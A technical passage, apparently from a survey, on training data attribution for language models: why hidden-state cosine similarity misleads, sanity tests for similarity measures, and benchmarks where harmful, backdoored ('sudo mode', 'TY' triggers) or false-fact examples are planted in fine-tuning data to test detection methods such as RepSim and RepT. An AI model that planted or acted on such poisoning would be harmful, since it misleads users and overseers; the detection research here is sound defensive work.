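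One token can dominate the cosine similarity between two texts' mean hidden states. Suppose the first token of every text has the same state, with norm 1,000, and all other tokens have states with norm 10 in unrelated directions. The mean vectors of two ten-token texts then have a cosine of 0.999, compared with 0 if the first token is excluded. For two 1,000-token texts the cosine is 0.91, so the score partly measures text length.

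Text length also affects measured cosines in practice. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that a programming language's measured similarity to English correlates with the average length of its code samples, with absolute rank correlations of up to 0.88 in CodeLlama and 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder.

The final state isn't always the safer choice. Mamba is a network that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), its final summaries of unrelated sentences had cosines of about 0.9999, while its averaged token outputs had a mean cosine of 0.453.

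### The component that every state shares

Hidden states often share a large component, as do the gradients of queries built on one template. The states (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, which drops to 0 if the shared 10 is removed. A set of vectors is anisotropic when the vectors concentrate in some directions instead of spreading evenly. Researchers usually measure anisotropy by the average cosine between random pairs.

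It would be convenient if the shared component raised every cosine equally and left the ranking alone, but it doesn't. Write each state as m + x, where m is the shared vector and x is the part specific to the text, at right angles to m. If m is much longer than x, then

cos(m + x, m + x′) ≈ 1 − ‖x − x′‖² / (2‖m‖²)

When hidden states share a large component, cosine similarity ranks texts by the Euclidean distance between their specific parts. Take the query (10, 1, 0) and the candidates (10, 3, 0) and (10, 0.5, 0.5). The first candidate's specific part points in the same direction as the query's, but it scores 0.982 while the second scores 0.998. Removing the shared 10 reverses the order, with scores of 1 and 0.71. The shared component most favors texts with short specific parts, which are close to the average of all texts. In a space with thousands of dimensions, where specific parts are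 often nearly perpendicular, the same few texts can rank high for many unrelated queries.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that two random words in GPT-2 had an average cosine of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, rising to almost 1 in the last layer. If a word has an average cosine of 0.95 with itself across different sentences, but random words average 0.99, the word's uses are less alike than random words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the random-pair average at each layer, which makes layers comparable. After the subtraction, the same word in different contexts became less similar with depth in all three models studied. The subtraction can't change a ranking within a layer, because it lowers every score by the same amount.

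*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports distances that help explain these cosines, using an average state for each word type. In GPT-2, the centre of these averages moves from 35 to 379 units from the origin over the layers. The distance from a typical average to the centre is about 0.8 times the centre's distance from the origin in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times at the last. If the specific parts were perpendicular to each other and to the centre's direction, these ratios would give cosines of 0.61 and 0.92, close to what Ethayarajh measured.

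### A few dominant dimensions

The shared component can be concentrated in very few dimensions. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so each dimension's contribution can be calculated. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reports that three of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's last layer contributed 97% of the average cosine similarity. In the second-to-last layer of another model, XLNet, a single dimension contributed 99.6%.

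A dimension with a large constant value would raise the average cosine without affecting which pairs look closest. To check for this, they deleted the top dimension and measured how well the remaining ones predicted the original cosines. The remaining dimensions explained under 5% of the variance in the second-to-last layer of BERT and under 3% in the last layer of XLNet, so nearly all the differences between pairs had come from one number per token. In the embedding layers of these models, deleting a dimension made little difference.

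These dimensions often responded to the full stop or to the first position in the input. Setting them to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet. This is a serious problem for attribution because a hidden-state cosine can depend almost entirely on coordinates that have little effect on the model's predictions.

### Measurements on newer models

In newer models, the pattern across layers varies. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured 21 models from five families, including Qwen3 and SmolLM3. The average cosine between random tokens passed 0.85 in the middle of every model and reached 0.99 in parts of Qwen3. In four of the families, it rose quickly, stayed high for most of the network and dropped sharply in the last two layers. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025)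 reports a different pattern for Llama models, with a jump at the second layer, stable values in the middle and another rise towards the end.

Schulte and Rügamer used the last token of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts and found much lower values in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, about 0.2 compared with about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B. The values were nearly flat across the layers in all three models. None of these models is among the 21, so the gap could come from the models, the choice of token or both.

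The size of the largest entries differs just as much. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with such large values in their middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50 to 90% of the variance in those layers, compared with hundreds of directions in the other models. An auditor can't assume that a result about cosine similarity in one model family holds in another.

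Holmström and colleagues also show that cosine similarity can miss information when a few directions dominate. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, the two strongest of 4,096 directions held 98% of the variance. A simple classifier given only those two directions couldn't identify which of ten languages a text was in, but when given the rest of the hidden state, which held the other 2%, it was right 96 to 99% of the time.

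### Centring, standardising and whitening

Three common corrections each require a sample of states from the chosen layer. Let μ be the sample's mean, σ the list of its per-dimension standard deviations, and Σ its covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together.

- Centring: h − μ
- Standardising: (h − μ) / σ, dimension by dimension
- Whitening: Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

Centring, or subtracting the mean hidden state, removes the component that the states share. It changes a cosine ranking but not a Euclidean one, because it leaves all distances the same. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centring lowered the mean cosine between cluster centres in a small Pythia model from 0.362 to 0.002. The mean has to come from many texts, because two texts centred on their own mean always have a cosine of −1.

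*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) points out that the average cosine is zero for any centred data, whatever its shape. A low average after centring therefore doesn't show that the dimensions now count equally. One dimension may still vary far more than the others and determine the result of every comparison.

Standardising deals with that case. Suppose the centred query is (4, 1) and the candidates are (5, −1) and (1, 2). The first candidate scores 0.90 and the second 0.65. If the first dimension has a standard deviation of 5 and the second of 1, the scores after standardising are −0.11 and 0.84, so the second candidate now ranks first. But standardising rescales each dimension separately, so it doesn't remove a dominant direction that runs diagonally across many dimensions.

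Whitening also handles diagonal directions, because it gives every direction the same variance. The cosine then has the same form as ℓ-relative influence, with the covariance matrix Σ in place of the Fisher matrix. But directions with almost no variance, which may be mostly noise, then count as much as the rest. Σ is also hard to estimate. With 4,096 dimensions and fewer than 4,096 examples, it has no inverse, and Rudman and Eickhoff advise using far more examples than dimensions. With a small fine-tuning set, the analyst has to blend Σ with a more stable matrix, which is called shrinkage, or estimate Σ from other text.

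Timkey and van Schijndel tested how well cosines matched human ratings of word similarity after several corrections. Standardising worked best overall and helped in nearly every layer. Centring alone helped most models, but not the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also had very large variance. The late layers had seemed much worse than the middle ones at capturing word meaning, but after correction they did about as well or better. Some apparent differences between layers may therefore come from the similarity measure. Human ratings can test whether similarities are plausible, but they provide little evidence about which training examples changed a model.

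*Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) gives the most direct figures on how much corrections reorder a ranking. It compares similarity scores for noun compounds before and after standardising. With Llama 2, the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.96 on natural English sentences but only 0.65 on neutral ones, so the same correction reordered the scores more on neutral sentences.

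Other measured effects of centring are small. In *From Associations to Activations* (2026), centring raised the average peak fit between behavioural and hidden-state similarity only from 0.665 to 0.691. Holmström and colleagues scored how much languages mix among each token's five nearest neighbours. Centring shifted this score by an average of 0.003 for single tokens and 0.043 for sentence means. The largest shifts, of up to 0.127, were in the most anisotropic models. Neighbours can change while a summary score stays the same, so these figures don't limit how much an auditor's top ten could change. They do suggest that centring needs more care with means than with single tokens.

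Making the dimensions equal may not always be the right choice. Rudman and Eickhoff found that fine-tuning models to be less isotropic usually improved their performance, so some dominant directions may be useful to a model. Centring and standardising take very little computation once the states are stored, so it makes sense to compute the ranking both with and without them. If the two rankings disagree, an analyst can't tell from the states alone which is right.

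### Rescaling without changing the predictions

Standardising changes the scale of each dimension, but in some models that scale is arbitrary to begin with, as Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They study matrix factorisation, a method for recommending products that predicts a user's interest in an item as the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Tripling the first coordinate of every item vector and dividing the first coordinate of every user vector by three leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, the user vector (3, 1) and the item vector (3, 1) have a dot product of 10, and so do the rescaled vectors (1, 1) and (9, 1).

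Tripling the first coordinate of every vector changes the cosines between items and can change which candidate ranks first. Suppose the query is (1, 1) and the candidates are a = (3, 1) and b = (1, 2). Candidate b ranks first, with a cosine of 0.95 to the query, compared with 0.89 for a. After the tripling, the query is (3, 1), a is (9, 1) and b is (3, 2). Candidate a now ranks first, with a cosine of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for b.

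Whether a model has this freedom to rescale depends on how training penalises large values. A penalty on the product of the user and item matrices doesn't change with the rescaling, so training doesn't favour any particular scale. In one version of that model, one of the allowed scalings makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. A separate penalty on each set of vectors fixes the scales, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of similarity.

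Switching to dot products doesn't help when the comparison is between two items. In the example, the dot product is 4 for a and 3 for b. If the first coordinate is divided by three instead of tripled, b ranks higher, with 2.11 to a's 1.33. Attribution with hidden states has this problem because it compares one text's state with another's, not with the output matrix.

The same freedom exists at the very end of a transformer. Llama and Qwen models divide the final hidden state h by its root-mean-square size, multiply each coordinate by a learned number called a gain, and apply the output matrix W:

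s = γ ⊙ h / rms(h), scores = W s

Here γ is the list of gains and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. For any diagonal matrix D with positive entries, replacing γ by Dγ and W by WD⁻¹ leaves the model's behaviour identical, because the scores are WD⁻¹Ds = Ws for every possible input. But the state s becomes Ds, which changes its cosines with other states. The output-head gradient score has this cosine as a factor, so it changes too. In models such as GPT-2, which use one matrix for both the input embeddings and the output, the replacement requires a separate copy of the matrix for the output, but the enlarged model still makes the same predictions.

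This matters for RepSim because common software returns the last layer's state after applying the gain. Standardising solves the problem, since tripling a coordinate also triples its standard deviation. Whitening also solves it, but centring alone doesn't.

Steck and colleagues expect deep models to have similar or larger problems, because different layers may be subject to different penalties. However, the exact argument doesn't carry over to the states between layers. Every layer divides its input by rms(h), which depends on all the coordinates. Stretching one coordinate would change this divisor by a different factor for each text, and no fixed change to the later weights could undo that. Rotating all the states would leave the divisor unchanged, but rotations don't affect cosines. The cosines between these states therefore aren't subject to the free rescaling that is possible after the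 final gain.

### Embeddings trained at unit length

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem is how people train the vectors. If training holds every item vector at length one, stretching a coordinate would change the length of some vectors, which rules out rescaling (unless the vectors leave some dimensions unused). Cosine similarity is then well defined and gives the same ranking as Euclidean distance. This applies to image-and-text models such as CLIP and many sentence-embedding models, which normalise their vectors inside the training loss. Bouhsine concedes that the original warning holds for deep networks whose layer scales arise implicitly, and for vectors normalised only after training.

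That concession applies to most language-model hidden states. Scaling them to unit length when computing RepSim does not remove a scale that training has already built in.

Dividing by rms(h) gives every state the same length during training, just before the gain, so the reply's uniqueness argument does apply at that point. Cosines computed from the last state before the gain therefore don't depend on an arbitrary D.

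But a cosine can be unique without being meaningful. CLIP's training raises the cosine between an image and its caption and lowers it for mismatched pairs, so the cosine reflects how well the two match. The loss in ordinary next-token training depends on dot products between a single hidden state and the rows of the output matrix. It never compares the states of two texts, so it doesn't require texts with similar content, or with a similar effect on the weights, to have states that point in the same direction. Such texts often have similar directions anyway, but experiments are needed to tell whether the closest training examples are the influential ones.

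## Sanity tests with class labels and randomised models

Hanawa and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of similarity measures for explaining a prediction with training examples. They wanted explanations that a user would accept, such as "this picture is a cat because it resembles these training pictures of cats". Nobody had a list of the correct examples to compare against, so they tested 14 measures on three requirements that any reasonable measure should meet.

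### The three tests

In the model randomisation test, the experimenter ranks the training examples for a query twice, once with the trained model and once with a copy whose weights are still random. The two models work differently, so the Spearman correlation between the rankings should be close to zero. A correlation near 1 means the measure gives much the same ranking whatever the model has learned, so the ranking can't explain the model's behaviour. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in 2018 for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered to a prediction.

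The identical class test checks whether the top-ranked training example belongs to the class that the model predicted for the query. A measure's score is the share of queries that pass. A measure that fails produces explanations like "this is a cat because a similar picture was a dog". Hanawa and colleagues argue that users who see such an explanation will distrust the model even when its prediction is right. They cite research on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to ignore an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

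For the identical subclass test, the experimenter randomly sorts the original classes into two new ones, A and B, and trains the model on the new labels alone. If cats and trucks both end up in A, the top-ranked example for a cat should still be a cat, although the training labels never separated the two. A measure that ranks a truck first fails for that query, because the truck shares the cat's label but doesn't resemble it. The test counts only queries that the model classifies correctly. Sorting the classes at random prevents a particular grouping, such as animals and vehicles, from favouring one measure.

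### Results on small models

The six datasets were handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), questions (TREC), news headlines (AGNews) and two tables of measurements (Vehicle and Segment). Hanawa and colleagues trained logistic regressions and small neural networks on 423 to 6,000 examples from each. The largest network had 2.2 million weights, and every other model had at most about 31,000. They repeated each test ten times with 500 test examples.

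| Measure | Class test | Subclass test | Randomisation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 | passed |
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 | passed |
| Relative influence (ℓ version) | 0.779 | 0.659 | passed |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 | passed |
| Last-layer cosine | 0.888 | 0.636 | passed |
| Last-layer dot product | 0.579 | 0.284 | failed |
| All-layer cosine | 0.871 | 0.738 | failed |

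The all-layer measure joins the hidden states of every layer into one vector. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), which reuses the class and subclass tests as a minimal requirement, reports that a random ranking scores 1/C when there are C equally common classes. This averages about 0.16 across these datasets. The influence function scored above this average overall, but on the MNIST network it scored 0.09, just below the chance score of 0.10.

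The averages in the table don't all cover the same models. Logistic regression has no hidden layers, so the hidden-state figures come from seven neural networks, while the gradient figures also include logistic regressions. On the seven networks alone, the gradient dot product's class score falls to 0.53, below that of the last-layer dot product. The all-layer cosine now scores slightly higher than the gradient cosine on the subclass test (0.74 against 0.72), but the gradient cosine still has a clear lead on the class test, at 0.99.

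An appendix reports a stricter version of the tests that requires all of the top ten examples to match. The gradient cosine still scored at least 0.84 on every class test. Its subclass score dropped to 0.04 on the news network and 0.01 on the smaller CIFAR-10 network, but stayed at 0.86 on the MNIST network. An auditor who reads ten examples instead of one will therefore often find some that look out of place, even with the best measure.

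### Last layer or all layers

The effect of layer choice is clearest in the largest network. With the last layer, cosine similarity scored 1.00 on the class test but only 0.32 on the subclass test, where picking at random from the correct half of the data would have scored about 0.2. With all layers, the subclass score was 0.71. A network that only has to separate A from B doesn't need to keep cats and trucks apart in its final state, but the earlier layers still hold much of the difference.

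Including the earlier layers made the ranking less dependent on training. The all-layer cosine ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with the random model's ranking on MNIST and 0.77 on Segment, though the correlation was close to zero on some other datasets. This is probably because even a random network passes on much of its input, so similar pictures get similar states before any training. The cosine between raw pixels, which uses no model, scored 0.94 on the class test and 0.95 on the subclass test for the MNIST network's queries, so a high score on data like these can come from the pictures alone.

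Hanawa and colleagues set a lenient threshold, failing measures whose correlation exceeded 0.7 on some datasets, although they expected chance correlations to fall between −0.088 and 0.088. The last-layer cosine passed with correlations of 0.24 on MNIST and 0.60 on Segment. The gradient measures in the table stayed within the chance range on every dataset. The test is worth repeating on any model whose last-layer states are used, since it only requires a second ranking from an untrained copy.

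### The same examples for unrelated queries

The news headlines show how the weaker measures fail. For a headline about John Kerry's lead in a California poll, the influence function's top training example was a sports story about the death of a Greek judo competitor. The influence function returned the same story for a headline about IBM hiring new workers. The gradient cosine returned a story about another Kerry poll for the first headline and another IBM story for the second.

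Hanawa and colleagues traced this to vector length, since the influence function is also a dot product, taken between vectors of the form H^(−1/2)g. In the smaller CIFAR-10 network, the same few images repeatedly ranked first for queries from different classes. Barshan and colleagues had seen similar repetition in another CIFAR-10 network. Across 10,000 queries, the five most helpful training images for each query included only 4,869 distinct images with plain influence, compared with 26,430 with relative influence.

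The appendix reports results for corrected versions of these measures, which compare the same vectors by cosine similarity or Euclidean distance. The Fisher kernel, one of these measures, uses the Fisher matrix in place of the influence function's Hessian. Switching it to cosine similarity raised its average class score from 0.23 to 0.96 and its subclass score from 0.18 to 0.71. The same change to the influence function gives relative influence, which raised the class score from 0.24 to 1.00 on the news network, but only from 0.10 to 0.12 on the smaller CIFAR-10 network.

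Length can't fully explain that last result, because the cosine of the uncorrected gradients scored 0.99 on the same network. The curvature correction is the most likely cause, though the experiments don't isolate what went wrong with it. On the news data, relative influence also still ranked the same training example first for both the Kerry and IBM headlines, a story about Yasser Arafat's medical records.

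### Do influential examples have to look right?

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) argues that the class and subclass tests are misleading. A model learning to recognise strings that contain the letter "a" also needs strings without it, because it learns the rule from the contrast. An example from another class can also matter more to a query than a typical example of the query's own class, if it lies near the boundary between the two classes and removing it would shift that boundary. A method that ranks such an example first is correct about influence but fails the test.

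This objection seems right for anyone who wants to know what changed the model. The retraining results from Barshan and colleagues fit it, since removing the odd-looking images chosen by plain influence changed the model as a whole far more than removing the more natural-looking ones. Sharing a class with the query is also weak evidence of influence. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses the removal of random examples from the query's class as the baseline for a retraining test, and a useful attribution method has to beat it.

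The class test also gives the gradient cosine an advantage, because a training example's gradient depends on its label, while hidden states in these classifiers don't include the label. At the output layer, the residual factor favours examples with the same label as the query. Hanawa and colleagues found that the residual cosine alone did about as well as chance on the subclass test. The gradient cosine's score of 0.753 on the subclass test is therefore better evidence that it captures resemblance than its near-perfect score on the class test.

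Hanawa and colleagues used the class and subclass tests to check plausibility and the randomisation test to check faithfulness. They described all three as minimal requirements that cover only limited aspects of plausibility and faithfulness. They restricted the study to similarity-based explanation and left other kinds, such as counter-examples, for later work. Their recommendation of gradient cosine is reasonable for showing users similar examples, but it doesn't follow that those examples caused the prediction.

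### How much the randomisation test shows

A random number generator would pass the randomisation test, because its two rankings would be unrelated. The influence function also passed, including on networks where its class score was no better than chance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that explain predictions by parts of the input, calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. It also describes a data randomisation test, in which the experimenter trains a second model on shuffled labels and checks that the explanations change. A similar test could check whether a ranking of training examples depends on what the model learned from the labels, which the comparison with random weights can't isolate.

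Failing the test is also harder to interpret than it seems. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) computed attribution scores on small image classifiers with random weights. One of the four methods did little better than chance. Scores from the other three, which included TracIn and the influence function, still partly predicted how the outputs of trained models would vary with their training data, and helped to find deliberately mislabelled examples. The best of them was TRAK, which compares randomly compressed gradients.

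Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-2 scores from before and after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. The scores from before fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.182 with the measured effects of changing the fine-tuning data, and those from after had a correlation of 0.161. The gap is small, and the earlier model was already pretrained, not random. But if the data and the network's design partly determine which examples matter, a good ranking should keep some of its order when the weights are random. A correlation of 0.78 is still a warning sign, because it means that what the model learned changed the ranking little.

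### Later tests on language models

Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) repeated the randomisation test in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, using BERT, an early transformer, fine-tuned for two classification tasks. They computed the gradient measures from the last linear layer only. On film-review sentiment, the rankings from the influence function and the gradient dot product had correlations of −0.30 and −0.29 with their random-model rankings, while the correlation for both cosine versions was −0.02. The correlations for the hidden-state measures were between 0 and 0.06. On the other task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, every correlation was close to zero.

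The negative correlations are odd, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues don't explain them. The correlations show that the dot-product rankings weren't independent of the random model's, since a partly reversed order is still a relationship. But they appeared on only one of the two tasks, so they are limited evidence against dot products.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also ran an experiment that does not assume a good example must share the query's class. They took test pairs for which BERT had wrongly decided that one sentence follows from the other because the two share many words. They then measured the word overlap within the training pairs that each method ranked highest. A method that finds the source of this mistake should return training pairs with high overlap.

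| Measure | Word overlap in top ten |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.40 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.44 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.56 |
| Hidden-state dot product | 0.44 |
| Hidden-state cosine | 0.56 |

Switching to cosine helped gradients and hidden states equally. Hidden states from a general sentence encoder not fine-tuned on the task scored 0.39 with cosine, so ordinary textual similarity doesn't explain the result. This test is closer to an auditor's problem than matching classes is, because it starts from an error and a suspected cause, but it doesn't show that the retrieved pairs taught BERT the shortcut.

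Free-form text has no class labels, so Hinterleitner and colleagues test whether gradient cosine can match a reworded example to its original, which they call a necessary condition for reliable influence rankings. When another model did the rewording, almost every part of the network passed. Even the weakest part, the attention key matrices, averaged 91.6%, so this version of the test does little to separate good layers from bad ones.

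The harder version of the test used answers written by the model under study, and accuracy varied more between parts of the model. Chance accuracy was 20%. Average accuracy was 25.6% for one of the three MLP matrices, 25.5% for the attention query matrices, 20.8% for the key matrices and 19.8% for the value matrices. The first and last layers did better than the middle ones. With 988 queries, the standard error of a single accuracy is about 1.3 percentage points, so the key and value matrices were indistinguishable from guessing.

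A correct ranking could still score low here, because the model had also learned from several other fine-tuning datasets, and its answer to a reworded prompt may depend little on the one example that the test counts as correct. K and Søgaard's objection applies here too, since the experimenter has again decided in advance which example should come first.

Sindlinger and colleagues deal with part of this problem by checking that their target examples mattered as a group. They remove every sentence with a chosen grammatical pattern or fact, train a second model on the rest, and confirm that it no longer reliably prefers the correct test sentence. They then rank training sentences by their influence on a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", minus their influence on the same sentence with "herself". This removes much of the influence that comes from shared words and topic.

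Even this check can't show whether each sentence is ranked correctly. A model may learn a pattern partly by combining related evidence, so a high-scoring sentence without the pattern could still have helped the model learn it. Sindlinger and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing patterns that mostly depend on particular words or rare sentence types, such as reflexive pronouns and questions beginning with "which".

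## Finding planted examples and measuring their effect

Experimenters can test an attribution method against a known answer by planting examples in the training data. They usually mix a few examples that teach one bad behaviour, such as complying with dangerous requests, into an ordinary fine-tuning set. After fine-tuning one model on the mixture and another on the ordinary examples alone, they check that only the first behaves badly. They then give the attribution method one of the bad answers as its query and count how many planted examples it ranks near the top.

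Comparing the two models shows that the planted examples caused the behaviour as a group, but not that each one mattered more than every ordinary example. Yet a method gets a perfect score only if it ranks every planted example above all the ordinary ones.

### Hidden states against influence functions

The insider-trading answer came from an experiment of this kind by Li and colleagues, published in the Findings of the EMNLP conference in 2025. They compared RepSim with three gradient methods on Llama 2 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. One was the plain gradient dot product, and the other two, LiSSA and DataInf, approximate the influence function. LiSSA estimates H⁻¹g iteratively, and DataInf replaces the inverse of an average with an average of inverses.

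The table gives their results, in percent, for the mixture of 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples. Accuracy is how often the top-ranked example was harmful. Coverage is the share of harmful examples among the top 20. A random ranking would average 8% on both.

| Method | Llama 2 accuracy | Llama 2 coverage | Mistral accuracy | Mistral coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.1 | 13.4 | 21.2 | 10.7 |
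| LiSSA | 0.3 | 14.3 | 21.2 | 10.8 |
| DataInf | 7.3 | 13.6 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| RepSim | 97.7 | 51.3 | 96.0 | 16.1 |

RepSim was clearly the best at picking the first example. Its coverage on Mistral was much weaker at 16.1%, or only about three harmful examples in the top 20. An auditor would get a good lead from reading the first example, but deleting the top 20 would leave most of the harmful data in place.

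On Llama 2, the dot product ranked a harmful example first only 0.1% of the time. A random ranking would do so about 8% of the time, so something was consistently pushing harmless examples to the top.

RepSim also performed best on backdoors, which are phrases, such as "sudo mode", that make the model comply when they appear in a prompt. When five different phrases were planted in the data, RepSim's top example on Llama 2 contained the same phrase as the query for every query, compared with 26 to 43% of queries for the gradient methods. At matching sentences that express the same emotion, RepSim scored 88.5% and the others 27 to 33%. All four methods scored at least 98% on a set of arithmetic problems, but this test was easy because each of its ten categories was a single question with the numbers changed.

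Li and colleagues conclude that influence functions work poorly on large language models. However, none of the three gradient methods normalised for gradient length, so the experiment can't show whether the problem is the gradients themselves or the unnormalised scores. Including gradient cosine similarity as a fifth method would have helped distinguish the two.

One of their explanations concerns the damping constant λ. They expect the Hessian of a LoRA-tuned model to have curvature in only a few directions, which would make (H + λI)⁻¹ close to I/λ and reduce the influence function to a dot product. This would explain why LiSSA and the dot product have nearly identical scores. But the approximation is good only in the flat directions, and the gradients may lie mostly in directions with high curvature. Where the curvature is 9λ, for example, (H + λI)⁻¹ shrinks a gradient's component to a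 tenth of what it would be in a flat direction.

Another explanation is that changes in the weights don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless examples and on harmful ones moved Llama 2's weights equally far, by 0.13 in their measure, but only the harmful examples made the model comply. This is weak evidence against influence functions because they multiply the movement by the query's gradient, so two equally long movements can have very different scores. The two fine-tuned models were also 0.18 apart, about the distance that two perpendicular movements of 0.13 would produce.

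### How RepT works

The same group then developed RepT, which Li and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. It has four steps:

1. Run a small set of task examples through the model and measure how similar each layer's hidden states are to those of the layer before. Choose the layer where the similarity is lowest, or the last layer if there is no single lowest point.
2. At that layer, take the hidden state of the last prompt token, for the query and for every training example.
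3. At the same layer, take the representation gradient at the first answer token.
4. Join the two vectors end to end, and rank the training examples by the cosine between their joined vector and the query's.

The hidden state just before the answer begins summarises the prompt, and the gradient adds information about the answer. If we ignore the final normalisation, the representation gradient at the last layer equals Wᵀe, where W is the output matrix and e is the residual, which RepSim does not use.

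The layer rule assumes that a sharp change between layers marks where the model's states are most relevant to the task. However, software often returns the last layer's states after the final normalisation, which makes them look unlike those of the layer before, whatever the task. The rule might therefore choose the last layer only because of how the software returns its states.

RepT can also score individual tokens within a retrieved example. It scales the gradient at every answer token to length one, sums the query's gradients, and takes the dot product of this sum with each token's gradient in the training example. In one test, the model had learned to give "Na" (sodium) as the symbol for silver, and the highest-scoring token in the training example was "Na".

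### The planted-data tests of RepT

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models with LoRA on four kinds of planted data:

- Harmful data: 250 harmful examples among 4,750 ordinary instructions.
- Backdoor: 5,000 instructions, 250 of which had the trigger "TY" at the start of the prompt and an insult in the answer.
- Silver error: 100 questions about silver, answered with "Na" instead of "Ag", among 900 ordinary instructions.
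- Canada error: 100 questions about Canada, answered with "Korea", among 900 ordinary instructions.

Fine-tuning on the harmful and backdoor sets produced the planted behaviour in at least 99% of test cases, and fine-tuning on the false facts produced it in 78 to 87%. Models fine-tuned on clean data never gave the false facts or responded to the trigger, though the clean Llama-3-8B model complied with 11.4% of the harmful requests.

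The table shows precision at 10 on Llama-2-7B. RapidIn is a compressed version of TracIn that also shuffles the gradient's entries. LoGra compresses each weight matrix's gradient with two small random matrices and applies a curvature correction.

| Method | Harmful | Backdoor | Silver | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Influence function | 0.001 | 0.053 | 0.759 | 0.602 |
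| DataInf | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.678 | 0.487 |
| TracIn | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.722 | 0.575 |
| TracIn, normalised | 0.635 | 0.124 | 0.688 | 0.655 |
| RapidIn | 0.018 | 0.048 | 0.194 | 0.152 |
| LESS | 0.904 | 0.121 | 0.363 | 0.468 |
| LoGra | 0.206 | 0.035 | 0.337 | 0.234 |
| RepT | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.973 |

RepT also keeps its precision further down the list. For harmful data, its precision among the top 250 examples was 0.988, compared with 0.240 for LESS. Only a perfect ranking would score 1 at this cutoff. RepT took 0.37 hours on this model, compared with 0.56 for LESS and 20 for the influence function. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, RepT's precision at 100 was 0.985, compared with 0.380 for LESS.

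The paper reports inconsistent scores for the baselines. For harmful data on the LoRA-tuned Llama-2-7B, the main results give a precision at 100 of 0.425 for LESS and 0.281 for normalised TracIn. A later table on compute requirements gives 0.851 and 0.683 for what appears to be the same test. RepT scores above 0.99 in both, so it clearly came first, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

### Why normalising helped on one task and hurt on another

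Li and colleagues applied layer normalisation to each gradient vector in TracIn. Layer normalisation usually subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, which gives every gradient the same length. This change raised precision at 10 from 0.035 to 0.635 on the harmful data, but lowered precision from 0.722 to 0.688 on the silver error.

The drop on Llama-2-7B is small, but the other two models show the same pattern more strongly.

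| Model | Harmful, TracIn | Harmful, normalised | Silver, TracIn | Silver, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.035 | 0.635 | 0.722 | 0.688 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.339 | 0.869 | 0.937 | 0.828 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.186 | 0.922 | 0.856 | 0.584 |

On the Canada error, normalising helped both Llama models and hurt Qwen.

Answer length probably explains much of this. Li and colleagues averaged the loss over an answer's tokens, so shorter answers had larger gradients. In their sample data, the harmful answers open long explanations, while the answers about silver are single sentences. A dot product would therefore rank the harmful examples lower and the silver examples higher, whatever the query. If so, TracIn's good score on silver comes partly from the same bias that ruins its score on harmful data. To check this, one could rank the silver data for an unrelated query and see whether the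 planted examples still came near the top.

LESS shows the same contrast, with 0.904 on harmful data and 0.363 on silver. These scores don't isolate the effect of cosine similarity, because LESS also uses Adam's step and compresses the gradients. Normalised TracIn also removes gradient length, but it scored almost twice as high on silver, so LESS's low score there must come at least partly from something other than cosine similarity.

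### What RepT's own variations show

Li and colleagues varied the parts of RepT one at a time. Using the hidden state and the gradient together worked better than using either alone. Averaging over all tokens gave worse results than using the two chosen positions.

The choice of layer mattered little for harmful data, where nearly every layer worked, though early ones did slightly worse. It mattered more for the false facts. RepT did better there at layers that differed from their neighbours, which gives the layer rule some support. The last layer also usually worked well.

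RepT still performed well on all four tasks when the cosine was replaced with a dot product. Its joined vectors have a similar length whether the answer is short or long, so normalizing them with the cosine changes little. For parameter gradients, switching to cosine helped only in some cases. RepT's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from its choice of vectors and tokens, and very little from its similarity measure.

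### How much the gradient half counts

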